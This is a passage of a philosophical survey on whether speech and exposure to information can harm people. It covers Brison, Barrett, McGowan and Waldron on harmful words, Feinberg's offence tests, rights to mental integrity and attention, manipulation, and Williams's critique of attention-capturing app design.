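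Part of Brison's case is that even if the state may restrict whatever causes physical hurt, it doesn't follow that it may restrict nothing else, just as "dogs may come in" doesn't imply that cats may not. The rhyme also confuses hurt with harm, which she defines as Feinberg does. A vaccination hurts for a moment but doesn't harm someone who chose to have it. A thrown stick doesn't always harm its target either, since it may only graze them. A libel can harm its victim by ruining their reputation, even if they never hear of it and feel nothing.

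Brison then compares psychic pain with physical pain. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed measuring pains by features such as how intense they are, how long they last and whether they lead to further pains. Brison holds that none of these features separates the two. Post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, can outlast a broken arm by many years. Emotions also involve the body, and researchers can detect them with a pair of electrodes on the skin.

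This is a good argument against exempting speech automatically, but it does not establish when speech harms. If every mental event is also a physical one, then even reading a bus timetable changes the brain, and a physical change alone cannot distinguish injuries from other effects. We still need to know how bad an effect is and how long it lasts. A defender of free speech could also drop the claim about minds and bodies and argue only that speech usually does less damage than other conduct. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer called this the "lesser harm hypothesis" and rejected it, but it is at least a claim that evidence could support.

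Charles Collier wrote a hostile reply to Brison's article, calling its approach "postmodern censorship theory". In *Speech and Other Acts*, Brison (2004) answered that she advocated neither postmodernism nor censorship. Her answer is fair, because one can think that insults injure people and still think that the state should not restrict most insults.

### Barrett on chronic stress

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett makes a biological argument in a 2017 New York Times essay, which Gulf News reprinted as *When is speech violent?* She asks readers to imagine a bully who threatens to punch them and, a week later, breaks their nose. Barrett argues that the punch isn't clearly more harmful than the threat, though most people would say it is, because a long spell of fear also affects the body. Under chronic stress, proteins called proinflammatory cytokines, which normally cause inflammation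 after an injury, can cause illness. Chronic stress also shortens telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that wear down with age. Because words can cause stress and prolonged stress can damage the body, Barrett concludes that some speech is a form of violence.

Barrett thinks people become ill from "long stretches of simmering stress", such as months of bullying or of worrying about their safety. She does not consider all upsetting speech harmful, because the nervous system evolved to cope with brief stress, and in her view an offensive idea in a lecture causes only that. When her students refused to debate the merits of eugenics, the movement for selective human breeding, she debated an African-American colleague instead, and they swapped sides halfway through. She thinks such exercises are unpleasant but good for students.

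Haidt and Lukianoff, in *Why It's a Bad Idea to Tell Students Words Are Violence*, accept that chronic stress can damage the body but deny that causing such damage makes something violence. In *The Coddling of the American Mind*, they suggest replacing words in the argument with a break-up or a heavy load of homework. Either can cause stress, and stress can do damage, but neither is an act of violence. They are right about violence, but their test doesn't refute the claim that words can harm, because words, like homework, can cause stress that does damage.

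Barrett's examples fit the biology less well than her general claim does. She thinks a university may refuse to host Milo Yiannopoulos, a right-wing provocateur, because he is part of "a campaign of abuse", but should allow the political scientist Charles Murray to argue that genes help to explain racial gaps in IQ scores, because he offers a hypothesis for debate. She separates the two cases by the speaker's manner and purpose, but the effects of stress depend on its amount and duration. A talk by Yiannopoulos lasts one evening, and students can stay at home. A student who hears every week, always politely, that their group is less intelligent might suffer more.

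The argument is much stronger for the abusive messages, which go on for months and make the recipient fear for their safety. That harm would be partly bodily, even though nobody had touched the recipient. The feed's dog videos don't frighten anyone, and if the feed damages the user's health, it does so mainly by taking away sleep.

### Bell and Cudd on where Mill's principle stops

Bell (2021), in *John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle and Free Speech*, argues that this research, which Mill could not have known about, should change how we apply his harm principle. Feinberg thought the criminal law needed a second principle, covering serious offence, because some conduct that harms nobody is still intolerable in public. Bell thinks a second principle is unnecessary and undesirable. In Bell's view, the harm principle already covers the speech that matters once we count the harm that bigoted speech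 does directly and its indirect effects through a wider system of oppression.

Bell would leave speech unregulated if it threatens no harm to people who have not consented to it. Bell would then apply Mill's Greatest Happiness Principle, a standard for judging acts and rules by their effect on overall happiness, to the remaining speech. In one of Bell's examples, which Steinhoff quotes, white students shout insults at an African-American student. Shouting the insults may matter as much to the white students as avoiding them does to their target. Bell breaks the tie by appealing to the public interest in finding the truth, equal concern for everyone and total happiness.

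In Bell's view, bigoted insults contribute little to the search for truth because nobody offers them for consideration and nobody can answer them. Steinhoff points out that Bell also says such an insult expresses the idea that its target is not the speaker's equal, which people can dispute. Steinhoff is right about that, but a student can dispute the idea just as well after reading it in an essay, so this does little to show that anything valuable depends on shouting it across a courtyard.

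Cudd's 2019 article, which is more about universities than Mill, challenges the boundary that people usually draw in his name between merely offensive words and physical harm or a credible threat of it. Cudd argues that some speech creates a hostile environment, in which its targets feel that they do not belong and are not safe. She does not conclude that universities may simply ban such speech, since the First Amendment binds many of them. One of her recommendations, which would not restrict anyone's speech, is that administrators openly acknowledge that women and minority students "pay a higher price for free speech". That is an empirical claim, and the trauma research she cites does not settle it.

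### Harm that words cause and harm that they constitute

The harms described so far, such as fear or illness, are effects of words. Some philosophers of language argue that words can also constitute harm, meaning that the harm is done in saying them. They build on J. L. Austin, who pointed out that we often do things by speaking. McGowan (2022) explains in *Beyond Speech Acts* that someone who says "I promise to cut the lawn on Saturday" is making a promise, not describing one. If the promise reassures a neighbour, the reassurance is a further effect.

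The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* gives the example of a "Whites Only" sign at a hotel. The sign may cause harm by humiliating a black traveller who reads it. It also closes the hotel to black guests, a social harm that affects even those who never see the sign.

Rae Langton developed this idea in the 1990s. One of her examples is a legislator in apartheid South Africa who declares that black people may not vote. The declaration ranks black people as inferior, permits others to discriminate against them and takes away a power they would otherwise have. It can do this only because the legislator has authority. Langton argued that pornography can rank women as inferior in a similar way, which requires the difficult further claim that its makers have authority over how their audience sees women.

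McGowan's account starts from the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a conversational score, a running record of what the people in a conversation take for granted and what they may appropriately say next. If someone mentions that their sister has bought a house, everyone else will normally take for granted that the speaker has a sister. The speaker has changed the score without needing any authority, and perhaps without meaning to. McGowan thinks the same happens in any activity that has norms, including everyday dealings between people of different races or sexes.

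McGowan's main example is an Asian woman walking to work during the COVID-19 pandemic. A young white man she has never met steps towards her and says angrily that he lost his job because of "your virus" and that she should go back where she belongs. According to McGowan, his outburst changes the norms of the encounter so that treating the woman as an outsider becomes acceptable, in addition to expressing a false opinion and perhaps frightening her. In her book *Just Words* (2019), McGowan argues that speech constitutes harm when it enacts a norm that prescribes that harm.

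If that is right, answering the man's opinion is a poor remedy. McGowan adds that "more speech", the standard American answer to hateful speech, puts the burden on the woman, who may not feel safe arguing with a stranger and may not be believed by bystanders. Speakers may also find it easier to introduce an assumption into a conversation than to remove it. Simpson (2013) calls this "asymmetric pliability" in *Un-ringing the Bell*.

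The idea also has a legal purpose, because debates about the effects of speech tend to end in a stalemate over costs and benefits. American law bans the hotel sign as an act of discrimination without weighing its contribution to public debate. It also treats hiring an assassin, fixing prices and offering bribes as acts, even though people do them with words. McGowan asks why the law should treat some racist remarks differently.

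The argument is weakest where it moves from a remark to a norm. In *'Discrimination Preferred'*, Caponetto and Cepollaro deny that everyday bigotry prescribes anything. They think it makes discrimination permissible, though not in a neutral way. This fits the example better, since a bystander who says nothing to the woman breaks no rule the man has laid down. But if the man only gives permission, someone still has to act on it before any further harm occurs. And if everyone on the pavement condemns him, it is doubtful that he has changed the norms. Whether he changes them depends on how others respond, which makes it hard to separate what his words do from what they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a general problem for the distinction. *Regulating Speech* (2024) argues that McGowan's focus on harm is itself misguided, because it is hard to show that ordinary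 speech is harmful, and showing it adds less to the case for regulation than she supposes.

### Waldron on assurance

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, is more concerned with posters and leaflets than with insults in the street. In a decent society, he argues, members of vulnerable minorities can go to work, take their children to school and walk into a shop without wondering whether others will treat them as equals. They have this assurance of equal standing partly because nothing around them suggests otherwise. A poster that reads "Muslims Out!" undermines it. Muslims who see the poster have reason to doubt that they can count on their neighbours, and people who share the sentiment see that they are not alone.

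Waldron compares such material to a "slow-acting poison" that accumulates "here and there, word by word", so the damage can't all be found in one poster. Leo's two apps raised a similar difficulty, and Feit's repair could help here too, by treating the posters together as the harmful event. Waldron distinguishes this harm from offence. A Muslim who finds the poster pathetic and feels no distress may still have less reason than before to expect equal treatment from the person behind the counter.

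How much assurance people lose is a factual matter, and it probably varies. If a town tears down a single poster the same morning, people may even end up surer of their neighbours. Where posters stay up for months and nobody objects, Waldron's description is more plausible. Katharine Gelber and Luke McNamara interviewed people who had experienced racist speech and found that the harms often lasted, and that interviewees did not experience face-to-face abuse and general propaganda as neatly separate. Such interviews are good evidence that this harm occurs, but they cannot establish how common it is or how much of it comes from words alone rather than from the discrimination that often goes with them.

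### Information hazards

Posters like these are hostile and usually misleading, but true and well-meant information can hurt people too. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This covers two very different cases, information that does harm directly and information that helps someone do harm.

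Some true information helps people hurt others. Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the general idea of using fission to make a bomb. Merely drawing attention to a promising method, even one already in print, can save an attacker from having to search for it. Other true information hurts the person who learns it. A spoiler ruins a film, and knowing the day of one's own death could make the years before it less happy. Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggests calling this second kind "knowledge hazards" and warns against using "information hazard" to mean only this kind.

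Only knowledge hazards bear on whether exposure itself can harm. The patient's diagnosis is a clear example. Reading a pathogen's sequence does not harm the reader, and if an attacker later uses it, the victims die of an infection, which nobody doubts is harm. Some information is hazardous in both ways. If a stranger posts a woman's home address online, the post helps others find and attack her, and learning of it may frighten her even if nobody ever comes.

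A hazard is only a risk, so calling a diagnosis a knowledge hazard does not mean that every patient who hears one suffers, or that doctors should keep quiet. But it does imply that words can harm without being false or malicious, since a diagnosis can hurt a patient even when the doctor is accurate and kind.

### Feinberg's bus

If truth and good intentions don't settle the matter, people who think exposure can harm need another way to separate serious cases from trivial ones. Many of the tests they could use come from Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985), although he designed them for offence rather than harm. Feinberg asks readers to imagine riding a crowded bus to an appointment they can't easily miss, and describes thirty-one unpleasant things that other passengers might do. Some passengers eat live insects, one wears a T-shirt that mocks the crucifixion, another wears a swastika armband,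 and another juggles a toy hand grenade and leers, hoping people will think it is real.

Feinberg does not think most of these passengers harm anyone, but he expects readers to feel that the law could reasonably stop some of them. His offence principle allows this, subject to strict tests of how serious the offence is. Seriousness depends on how intense the reaction is, how long it lasts and how widely other people would share it. It also depends on how easily people could have avoided the experience, whether they consented to it or knowingly took the risk, and whether they are unusually sensitive. Getting off the bus is inconvenient, so offended passengers are in a worse position than someone who can shut an offensive book.

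These tests for offense can also be applied to harm, even though the doctor doesn't offend the patient and the videos don't offend the app's user.

| Test | True diagnosis | Abusive messages | Video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Often severe | Severe if the threats are credible | Slight at any one moment |
| Duration | Weeks or longer | Months | A few hours, on many nights |
| Avoidability | The patient could decline to hear it | Low if the sender keeps changing numbers | The user can close the app, but the design may make stopping harder |
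| Consent | Usually, by agreeing to the test | None | To watching, but perhaps not to the methods that prolong it |
| Unusual sensitivity | No, most people would be afraid | No, most people would be afraid | Depends on how many users lose sleep |

Feinberg then weighs the seriousness of the offence against the value of the conduct. He considers how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, how useful it is to society, whether they could do it elsewhere and whether they act from spite. This settles two of the cases. The diagnosis may hurt more than anything else in the table, but the doctor has an excellent reason to give it and the patient usually wants to know. The sender of the messages has no comparable reason, and every test counts against them.

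The feed falls in between. The user could have avoided the late night by closing the app, just as a reader can shut a book. But a book doesn't start its next chapter by itself, and the company could remove autoplay without removing any videos, so the design might fail a test that the videos pass. The low intensity of the effect counts in the company's favour. Whether its duration outweighs that depends on how much sleep users lose over a year.

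Feinberg also thought that offence can turn into harm. Bell's standard of incapacitating suffering comes from Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984). By that standard, the person who dreads the phone but carries on with life has not been harmed. Someone who accepts the simple argument would set a lower threshold and say that this person has been harmed, though less seriously. Wright (2024), in *Harm and Offense Today*, writes of an increasing overlap between offence and harm, and even of their "indiscriminability".

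### Do break-ups and bad reviews become harms?

The most common objection to this view is that it counts far too many things as harmful. A woman who breaks up with her boyfriend lowers his well-being with a few words. A critic can do the same to a novelist, and a doctor to a patient. Steinhoff makes a similar point against Bell, arguing that if sexist jokes harm women because women may absorb the message, sermons about women's inferiority probably do too. Steinhoff also doubts that such jokes do more damage than a mother's remark that her daughter should eat fewer cookies.

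The natural reply is that these things can harm people, but that harm alone is not enough reason to condemn or ban them. Surgeons harm patients by cutting them open, yet nobody concludes that surgery should be illegal. Leaving a partner may cause months of misery, but people are entitled to end relationships, and banning breakups would be far worse. A fair but negative review hurts the writer and helps readers. Mill accepted that people who succeed in a competitive examination gain from the disappointment of those who fail, and he denied that the losers have any right to be spared it. Many other harms are too small to bother with, such as a sarcastic remark that spoils someone's lunch.

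Feinberg's followers avoid the complaint by narrowing the definition of harm. Cohen distinguishes pains, such as the ache after a good workout, from hurts, which set back a person's interests, and from harms, which are hurts that also involve a wrong. A broken heart is a hurt, and is a harm only if someone inflicted it wrongfully. But even this narrow definition includes trivial cases. On Cohen's account, a guest who insists on making an unwelcome speech in your living room harms you, though Cohen would not want the police to come. So he too needs a rule about which harms are worth acting on.

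Opponents' better objection is that the reply brings back the scope problem that McLeod and colleagues raised. If nearly every unwelcome remark counts as a harm, people's freedom depends on officials weighing harms and benefits correctly. Bell's second stage is especially vulnerable to this objection, because a government that dislikes a group can easily persuade itself that silencing the group would increase total happiness.

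One answer is to keep a wide concept of harm but limit which harms the law may consider. *Free Speech Consequentialism* proposes that courts weigh the harms of speech sparingly, and only when they resemble harms from other conduct. Under this rule, months of threats could count because they resemble stalking. The novelist's wounded pride would probably not, because the law does not generally protect people from disappointment, whatever its cause. This restores much of the protection Mill wanted, but the limit on state power now comes from a separate rule about what courts may weigh. People who accept the wide view of harm have to defend that rule on its own merits.

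## The view that the wrong lies in violated rights, not in harm

Some philosophers think the most objectionable thing about a persistent caller or a manipulative app is that they interfere with a person's mind without permission. In their view, arguing over whether exposure harms people misses this objection, which can be sound even if the person ends up no worse off.

### The stranger who takes a nap

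The standard example comes from Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves no trace. You are no worse off than you were before or would otherwise have been, and you are not in a bad state, so the main accounts of harm imply that he has not harmed you. Yet he has obviously wronged you, and most liberals think the law may forbid what he did.

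Ripstein concludes that liberals should replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", under which the state may restrict conduct only to protect people's independence from one another. The name comes from Mill, who wrote, a few sentences after stating the harm principle, that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign".

A defender of Mill can reply that there are several harm principles. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, warns that many objections to "the" harm principle affect only some of them. For example, one version lets the state ban a harmless act if permitting it would lead to harm. If the law allowed strangers to nap in empty houses, people would buy stronger locks and feel less safe at home, so this version allows a ban. But it doesn't explain your complaint, which is that a man slept in your bed, regardless of what would happen if others did the same.

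Taking someone's attention could be a similar wrong, but our minds are much more open to others than our bodies are. Other people change what we think and feel all day, usually without asking, and we rarely object. Anyone who extends Ripstein's point to attention therefore has to show that we have this kind of authority over our minds and explain which influences violate it.

### A right to mental integrity

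The usual argument is an analogy with the body. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) describes an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a little sterile salt water. The injection makes the intrusion a worse wrong, even though it has no noticeable effect. A right to bodily integrity, meaning a right against significant interference with one's body without consent, explains why. A right to mental integrity would protect the mind in the same way.

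The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel had proposed such a right in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), as part of a broader right to "mental self-determination". They found it odd that cutting someone's hair can be a crime while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. They also argued that anyone who thinks people own their bodies has a compelling reason to think people own their minds, since the mind is even more central to who someone is. Their examples of interference include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant and an online shop that uses subliminal images.

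Douglas and Forsberg think that Bublitz and Merkel sometimes draw conclusions too quickly. Governments plainly should not use brain technology to rewrite citizens' desires, but this might be only because doing so would cause more harm than good. To show that more than harm is involved, Douglas and Forsberg compare two well-meaning baristas. One slips a mild antidepressant into a gloomy customer's coffee, and the other slips an asthma drug into a wheezy customer's. The drugs interfere with the customers' bodies to a similar degree, yet giving the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a further way. But Douglas and Forsberg do not claim to have shown that the law should recognise the right.

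Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, defends a moral right against mental interference. In his example, your housemate Lucien is gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you attach electrodes to his head and run a small current through the mood centres of his brain, which cheers him up for a week. Douglas holds that you have wronged Lucien even though he is better off. He then changes the case to rule out other explanations of the wrong.

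| Variant | What changes | Explanation that no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | A brain tumour fixes Lucien's gloom at a level he cannot alter | You reduced his control over his mood |
| Spiked Coffee | A barista's drug is already causing the gloom | You made his mood depend more on other people's interference |
| Dream Modulation | The drug causes gloom only in wordless dreams that he never remembers | You interfered with his autonomous or rational thinking |

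You still interfere with Lucien's body in all three variants, so Douglas imagines a current that changes Lucien's brain just as much without affecting his mental life. That seems a lesser or different wrong, and Douglas infers that part of the wrong in the dream case is interference with the mind.

The original case is convincing, but the later steps require a firm judgement about slightly improving a dream that nobody will remember. Some readers will have no such judgement, or will object only to the electrodes. These cases also act directly on the brain, whereas the abusive messages and the video feed work by exposure. Douglas gives one example of exposure, in which you brighten Lucien's dream by playing a buzzing sound that he unconsciously associates with good news. Douglas finds it plausible that this too is mental interference, but admits it's hard to say why.

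### Which influences infringe the right

The size of an effect on someone's mind can't alone determine whether it infringes their mental integrity. A good argument may change someone's mind more than a drug would, but Douglas and Forsberg doubt that the argument infringes mental integrity. They leave open how large an effect must be and which means of producing it count.

Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, compares three accounts of what that right protects. One says that people have a right to control their own mental states. This is hard to apply because nobody has much such control. We can't concentrate at will or choose what to believe. Another, from Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, limits the right to harmful interference that acts directly on the brain. Ligthart objects that this would exclude threats of violence, which human rights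 law already treats as possible infringements. Requiring harm would also exclude secretly stimulating someone's brain to make them happier. Nor is harm enough to establish an infringement, because a loved one who sincerely calls you a disappointment may hurt you badly without infringing any right.

Ligthart prefers the third answer, a right against *significant* interference without consent, and accepts that the threshold is vague. Courts often work with vague thresholds, and they can still find an interference justified. But a significance test doesn't distinguish the drug from the good argument.

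Other philosophers focus on how an influence works. Ratoff (2024), in *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, analyses this right as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026) takes a similar approach. On this account, the right protects people against some actions that change their mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Subliminal images and loot boxes (randomised rewards in computer games) can both infringe it.

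Two examples in Douglas's *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?* (2025) show how the test works and where it runs into difficulty. Ingrid truthfully tells Jarvis that a lion is loose nearby, and his stress hormones surge. He can hardly prevent the surge, but it is a response to a good reason to be alert, and it probably wouldn't happen if he knew Ingrid was a prankster. Octavia wears perfume on a date, which makes Pim feel more attracted to her. His response may have nothing to do with reasons, yet few people would say she has trespassed on his body. Douglas's 2024 article raises the same difficulty for the mind.

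How the test applies to a feed is less clear. Douglas and Forsberg say that a bottomless newsfeed might infringe mental integrity, as might a nudge such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* describes Douglas as treating nudges as interference that calls for protection, but Douglas and Forsberg claim only that this is possible. A user who keeps scrolling because the videos are good is responding to a reason, but one who no longer enjoys them and scrolls from habit may not be.

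Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, would either drop the right or define it much more narrowly. They argue that familiar ideas such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy and harm already explain most cases, and that if the right were loosely defined, violations would be everywhere. Lucien's dream may be an exception, but it is too unusual to show that criticising an app requires a new right.

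### From mental integrity to a right to attention

Chomanski (2022), in *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy*, argues for a right to attention as follows:

1. People have a right to bodily integrity.
2. If they have that right, they also have a right to mental integrity.
3. If they have a right to mental integrity, they also have a right to attention.
4. So people have a right to attention.

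For the second step, Chomanski relies on Douglas and Forsberg's point that the usual justifications for protecting the body, such as self-ownership and autonomy, also apply to the mind. The third step rests on how much of mental life depends on attention. According to various theories, we need attention to act, to perceive objects accurately or to be conscious of anything. Chomanski imagines a technology that lets one person control what another perceives, believes and desires. It would be absurd to tell the victim that their mind was still protected, and Chomanski thinks attention is as central as perception, belief and desire.

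The resulting right has two main parts. You may direct your attention as you please, and others have a duty not to distract you against your will. The right covers both the attention you direct voluntarily and the attention a sudden noise draws. Each part has exceptions. A bus driver has to watch the road, and paramedics treating an injured person may disturb someone reading in a park. You can waive the right, as a basketball player does by taking free throws in front of a hostile crowd.

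The third step is the weakest. A right to bodily integrity protects the heart, which is as central to the body as attention is to the mind, but a friend who makes your heart race by telling you exciting news doesn't infringe that right. Similarly, the importance of attention shows that *some* interference with it would be wrong, such as controlling it with a device, but not that everyone who draws your attention to something needs your permission.

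Two earlier writers defended a right to attention. Jasper Tran argues that a legal right follows from existing American law, while Anuj Puri bases a narrower right to "attentional privacy" on people's fundamental interests. Both accuse digital businesses of violating these rights. Puri objects to "hypernudges", which are nudges that a company tailors to each user with personal data, and to "supernormal stimuli", which trigger evolved responses more strongly than natural stimuli do. He comes close to calling their effect coercion.

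Unlike Tran and Puri, Chomanski derives the right from mental integrity and takes no position on whether digital businesses routinely violate it. In Chomanski's view, they violate it only if their interference is significant, lacks consent and has no adequate justification. Chomanski considers the first two conditions largely empirical and notes that a defender of these businesses could say that users willingly trade some attention for services they value.

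### What makes manipulation wrong

Someone who doubts that there is a right to attention might object to manipulation instead. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and *Enslaving Minds* notes that they generally think it can sometimes be justified.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weak points in how people make decisions. On this account, a feed's ranking system is a better candidate for manipulation than endless scrolling, because users can see that the videos never stop but not how the app picked the next one. But manipulation may not need to be hidden. A mother who sighs that she'll be spending Christmas alone again may be manipulating her son even if he knows exactly what she's doing.

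On another view, manipulators bypass their target's reason. Autoplay fits this view fairly well, because the next video starts before the viewer has decided to watch it. But Octavia's perfume also fits, which suggests that bypassing reason isn't always wrong. On Robert Noggle's account, as Douglas describes it, manipulation has to leave the target with a false, irrational or otherwise faulty mental state. A scientist who secretly implanted a true and reasonable belief would then be interfering with someone's mind without manipulating them.

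Sophie Gibert, in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), holds that manipulation is wrong when it interferes with people's moral rights. This helps explain why we condemn a swindler who manipulates a pensioner into handing over savings, but not a friend who tricks someone into attending their own surprise party. It also means we can't tell whether a manipulative feed wrongs its users until we know what rights they have. The feed may violate a right to attention, if users have one. Otherwise, the critic has to find some other right that it violates, such as a right against deception.

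So Gibert's view can't help establish a right to attention. Douglas also avoids defining mental interference in terms of manipulation, because the boundaries of manipulation are so contested and the category may be too varied for a single right to cover.

### Asking a stranger the time

The most obvious objection to a right to attention is that it seems to forbid ordinary interactions. A tourist who asks a commuter the time redirects the commuter's attention without permission, and asking for permission would redirect it too. Douglas says that similar acts, such as complimenting a stranger's outfit or pointing out a sunset, wrong no one. His research project's description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, calls the worry about such mundane influences the most important objection to a right to mental integrity.

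One reply is that these interruptions are trivial. Chomanski sets no exact threshold but suggests that a distraction is probably too minor to count if, for example, it is brief, rare, harmless or easy to avoid. Asking someone the time once meets all four conditions. By contrast, Chomanski thinks that talking loudly throughout a play violates the audience's right to attention.

Comparing minds with bodies makes this reply less convincing. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New Book*, Douglas mentions a stranger who strokes the back of your neck on a packed train, which wrongs you though it too may be brief and harmless. Ligthart explains that European human rights law treats even a cheek swab without consent as an interference with bodily integrity. If minds deserve the same protection as bodies, it is puzzling that a touch counts as a violation when a longer interruption doesn't. The best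 explanation is probably that people who live together can avoid stroking each other's necks but can't avoid constantly affecting each other's minds. That justifies a higher threshold for minds, but it also makes the two rights less alike.

A company that sends the same person forty notifications a day can less easily defend itself by calling them trivial. Each one takes a second or two, so none would count as significant by itself. But if the threshold applies to the whole pattern of conduct, as Chomanski's mention of rarity suggests, the notifications together might exceed it.

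A second reply, from Ligthart, is that someone who reads the news or goes to a crowded pub implicitly consents to the effects on their mind. This is plausible for the pub, but less so for a commuter who has to use the street to get to work. And if the tourist's question were permissible only because the commuter had consented, the commuter could make it wrong by wearing a badge that says "I do not consent to questions". Ignoring the badge might be rude, but it would hardly violate a right. Consent matters more once the commuter has said no. If the tourist then follows the commuter down the street and keeps asking, the commuter has a real complaint.

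A third possible reply is that the commuter can just walk on, but you can wrong someone who could easily have avoided what you did. In Douglas's example, you still wrong Lucien even if he knew about your plan and could have locked his bedroom door but never got round to it. Similarly, Ripstein's stranger wouldn't be entitled to a nap just because you had left the door open. So a company can't defend its methods merely by saying that users could have closed the app. If users know what the app is doing and stay anyway, that may be evidence that they consent, but then the defence depends on their consent, not on how easily they could leave.

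The tourist's question is innocent partly because its influence is small and partly because it gives the commuter a reason to check the time and lets the commuter decide whether to answer. A right against influences that are both significant and insensitive to reasons would therefore permit the question, along with most conversation and argument. Perfume would remain a hard case if its effect were large. But a right this narrow would cover much less of what apps do than Tran and Puri want, because many users scroll for reasons they would readily give.

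### Consent in place of damage

If this view is right, someone can show they were wronged without proving damage. The view therefore covers the recipient of abusive messages who dreads the phone but can still function. Once the recipient has told the sender to stop, the sender wrongs them by continuing, whether or not the dread counts as harm.

It is less clear which right he violates. Fear of a credible threat is sensitive to reasons, like Jarvis's fear of the lion, so the right Douglas describes may not cover it. Ligthart's broader right would cover it, and a separate right against threats and harassment might too.

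A doctor who tells a patient their diagnosis against their wishes may wrong them even if the news does them good. International declarations on genetics, which Douglas and Forsberg mention, already recognise a right not to know one's genetic information. The doctor might still have a good enough reason to speak, for example if the patient could infect others.

On this view, whether the feed wrongs a user depends on whether consent to watching videos extends to methods of prolonging use that the user doesn't know about or can't turn off. Suppose a company explained those methods, let users refuse them and stopped the feed at an hour they chose. A user who knowingly allowed the methods, overrode the stopping time and slept for four hours could hardly complain of a violated right, though the lost sleep might still be a harm. But a company that secretly used subliminal images would wrong even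 a user who closed the app at ten and slept well.

Damage still affects how serious a violation is. Ligthart argues that an interference that causes anxiety or distress needs a stronger justification than one that doesn't. Douglas suggests in "Protecting Minds" (2026) that the importance of the mental state may also matter, so changing someone's attachment to a dead friend could be worse than changing a passing mood. Not every violation justifies state intervention. In an example from Chomanski, a student's roommates loudly praise a board game while she is trying to study. They violate her right to attention, but calling the police would be excessive. A regulator who wants to restrict a feed would probably still have to show that it does more damage to users than the roommates do to the student.

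## The view that attention-capturing design is a distinct kind of harm

Many critics of social media think an app can harm its users by the way it holds their attention, even if nothing it shows would hurt anyone. On this view, taking down bad videos would not address the main problem, which is autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and a ranking system that learns what each user finds hard to resist.

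A harm has to meet two conditions to be distinct in this sense. First, it must remain when every item shown is harmless. If a feed makes a teenager miserable by showing videos about dieting, the complaint is about the videos or the decision to recommend them. Second, it must be more than the loss of time and of whatever the user would have done with it. Someone who stays up until three watching dog videos is as tired the next day as someone kept up that late by a detective novel or a neighbour's party.

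The second condition excludes some serious harms, such as lost sleep. A company that causes lost sleep may be to blame for it, but critics wouldn't need a new category of harm if that were all they had in mind. Philosophers have offered at least four arguments that attention-capturing design also does a distinct kind of harm.

### Williams and the faulty satnav

In *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy*, James Williams (2017), a former Google strategist who trained as a philosopher at Oxford, asks readers to imagine a new satnav. It works on the first trip. On the second it leaves you a few blocks from your destination, on the third you end up miles away, and when you ask it to take you home it plans a drive of several hours to another city. You would return it to the shop, but Williams thinks we put up with the same behaviour from the technologies that guide us through information,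 whose makers design them to move us towards goals that may not be our own.

Williams (2018), in *Stand Out of Our Light*, argues that attention-capturing design damages the will, though people dismiss its effects as minor annoyances. In the chapter *The Citizen is the Product*, he divides attention into three "lights", loosely following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of how the will is structured.

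| Light | What it lets people do | An invented example of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Keep their mind on the task in hand | A student checks one notification and forgets the essay |
| Starlight | Live by their longer-term goals and values | A father who wants to be close to his children spends most evenings on his phone |
| Daylight | Reflect and reason, and so decide what to value | He no longer asks himself whether he wants to spend his evenings this way |

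In the chapter on *The Starlight*, Williams quotes the philosopher Neil Levy, who thinks people want their lives to express their central values and to make sense as a story. People who lose that story feel divided, which Williams considers a much deeper distraction than forgetting an essay.

The argument can be set out like this:

1. People need to be able to act on their intentions, live by their values and reason about what to value.
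2. Each of these abilities depends on attention.
3. Attention-capturing design steers attention towards companies' goals, which often conflict with users' own.
4. Over time, this weakens the abilities.
5. So attention-capturing design harms users, whatever it shows them.

This harm would meet the first condition, since even dog videos can distract people. Whether it meets the second depends on step four. Some of Williams's examples involve only lost time, as when a parent watches another episode of *Game of Thrones* instead of having a serious talk with their anxious child. That may be a bad choice, but the parent can still have the talk tomorrow. Similarly, a traffic jam makes a driver late without making them worse at driving. To meet the second condition, Williams needs to show that feeds make people less able to direct their attention.

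Williams offers the three lights as a way of exploring the problem and makes no scientific claim for them, so the evidence for step four has to come from elsewhere. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, treat paying attention to the right things as a moral skill and discuss evidence that recommendation algorithms can undermine it. Someone who relies on a ranking system to pick out what deserves notice may get less practice at noticing things unprompted, such as that a friend has gone quiet. But people recover skills with practice, and if this one came back after two weeks without the app, the loss would be real but slight.

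### Books and schools steer attention too

Many respectable people and institutions steer attention. Schools decide what children will look at for six hours a day without asking them, and novelists end chapters on cliffhangers so that readers will start the next one.

Williams can reply that steering is objectionable only when it takes people away from their own goals. Schools are supposed to strengthen the ability to reason, and people buy thrillers hoping to be gripped. Williams has no reason to deny what this reply implies, that a school that taught only obedience could damage its pupils' "daylight" more than any app.

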